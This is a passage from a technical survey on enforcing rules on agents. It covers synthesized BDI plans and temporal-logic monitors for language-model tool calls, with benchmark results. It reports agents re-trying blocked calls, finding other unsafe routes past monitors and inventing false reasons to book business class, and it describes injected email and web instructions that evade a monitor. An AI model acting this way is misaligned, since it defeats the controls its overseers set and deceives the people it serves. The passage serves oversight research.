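Another method is to derive the plans from a formal goal, so that they are correct by construction. ATLantis, the tool that Léveillé presents, does this without a learned model. The user supplies a model of the environment and a goal in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). For every combination of what the agent might or might not know, ATLantis uses a model checker to find a strategy that achieves the goal, and writes the result as an AgentSpeak plan. In the test case, two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns must meet at a treasure and mine it together. ATLantis generated 11,025 plans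 for one of them, and producing the results took just under five minutes.

The generated guards are mutually exclusive, so the order of the plans does not matter. Whenever its beliefs change, the agent drops its intentions and chooses again, which keeps it from following an outdated plan for many steps. But a person can hardly review 11,025 plans, so the method relies on an accurate model of the environment. Léveillé warns that small mistakes in the model can produce plans that behave badly, and that the method does not suit environments where an action can have several outcomes. The guarantee is also incomplete, because if no strategy works for everything the agent considers possible, ATLantis looks for one that works for some of the possibilities and uses that. A requirement about danger needs a stricter rule that gives the agent no plan in such a case.

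A shield works the same way no matter who or what wrote the plan. It also covers sub-plans, so a developer can attach one to a hand-written top-level plan and let a model generate the plans below it.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Agents built directly on language models usually have no plan library. The model chooses tool calls one at a time, each a request to run an outside function, such as looking up an order or booking a flight. There is no complete program to search in advance, so recent work puts the monitor between the model and its tools.

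Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, give the example of an agent that books business trips under a company's rules. For a given route, three of the requirements are

- ¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance
- □(under_500_km → □¬book_flight)
- ◇(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed)

with the names slightly simplified. The first formula, in which W is "weak until", forbids any booking before a distance check. The second rules out flights on short routes. The third, an "eventually" formula, requires a successful booking. A session with a language model has an end, which the agent announces with a special call. MENTOR refuses that call while the booking is outstanding, until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls. In this way a monitor can enforce "eventually" as "before the end".

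MENTOR also checks further ahead than the BDI shields. It models the session as a game between the agent and its environment, and computes in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable. It blocks both these calls and calls that break a rule immediately. After blocking a call, it sends the agent the rule that applied and suggests a permitted call.

Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order", Agent-C makes the model generate another. ContrAgent, from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), checks each finished call before the tool runs. *VIGIL* (2026) similarly turns each decision into a single query to an automatic solver. The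 table gives some of the results.

| System and model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Follows the rules | 77.4% | 100% |
| | Completes the task within the rules | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Follows the rules | 83.7% | 100% |
| | Completes the task within the rules | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refuses forbidden tasks | 32% | 98% |
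| | Completes permitted tasks | 91% | 90% |
| MENTOR, Llama 3.1, banking | Succeeds in all of five attempts | 0% | 76% |
| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini, retail | Succeeds in all of five attempts | 21% | 40% |

The 100% figures are not very surprising, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the written rules. The more informative result is that the agents still completed their tasks. In the ContrAgent tests, putting the rules in the model's instructions also raised refusals of forbidden tasks to 94%, but lowered completion of permitted tasks to 64%. With a second language model as judge, completion fell to 24%. On a weaker model, instructions produced refusals on only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 98% because its verdict does not depend on the model.

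Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that run-time monitoring is the most mature form of enforcement, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study they highlight, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and stress that the result needs replication. The newer results show that an agent can remain useful when monitored, at least on tasks with explicit written procedures.

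What the agent does after a block probably matters a lot. Anand and colleagues observed that when a monitor only blocks calls, agents often keep repeating the forbidden one. A BDI agent with a shield cannot do this, because it has a finite list of plans and crosses off each one it has tried. A language model has no such list, so the developer has to limit the number of attempts. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes giving the agent a fixed number of attempts, after which it has to decline the task and name the check it could not pass.

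#### Rules without beliefs

These formulas refer to calls, their arguments and their results, because a language model has no belief base in which a monitor could look up `human(aisle)`. A rule such as "never select a task you believe would endanger a human" therefore cannot be translated directly, so whoever writes the rules has to list which calls are dangerous and under what conditions.

This prevents the agent from satisfying a rule merely by believing something false. Without a monitor, the booking agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. MENTOR takes the urgency from the user's request instead, so inventing a reason does not help. However, it uses another language model to extract that information, and an extraction error has the same effect as a faulty sensor on a robot.

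Errors can also arise in writing the formulas, and a monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. MENTOR uses language models to translate a company's manual into logic and test the result on sample sessions. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests does not prove that the formulas capture every rule. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a framework for checking sequences of tool calls, describes matching the words of a requirement to the right events as a persistent problem.

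An agent can also cause harm without making a malicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which someone hid instructions in an email or web page that the agent read. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it wrote to the user, which a monitor on tool calls does not check.
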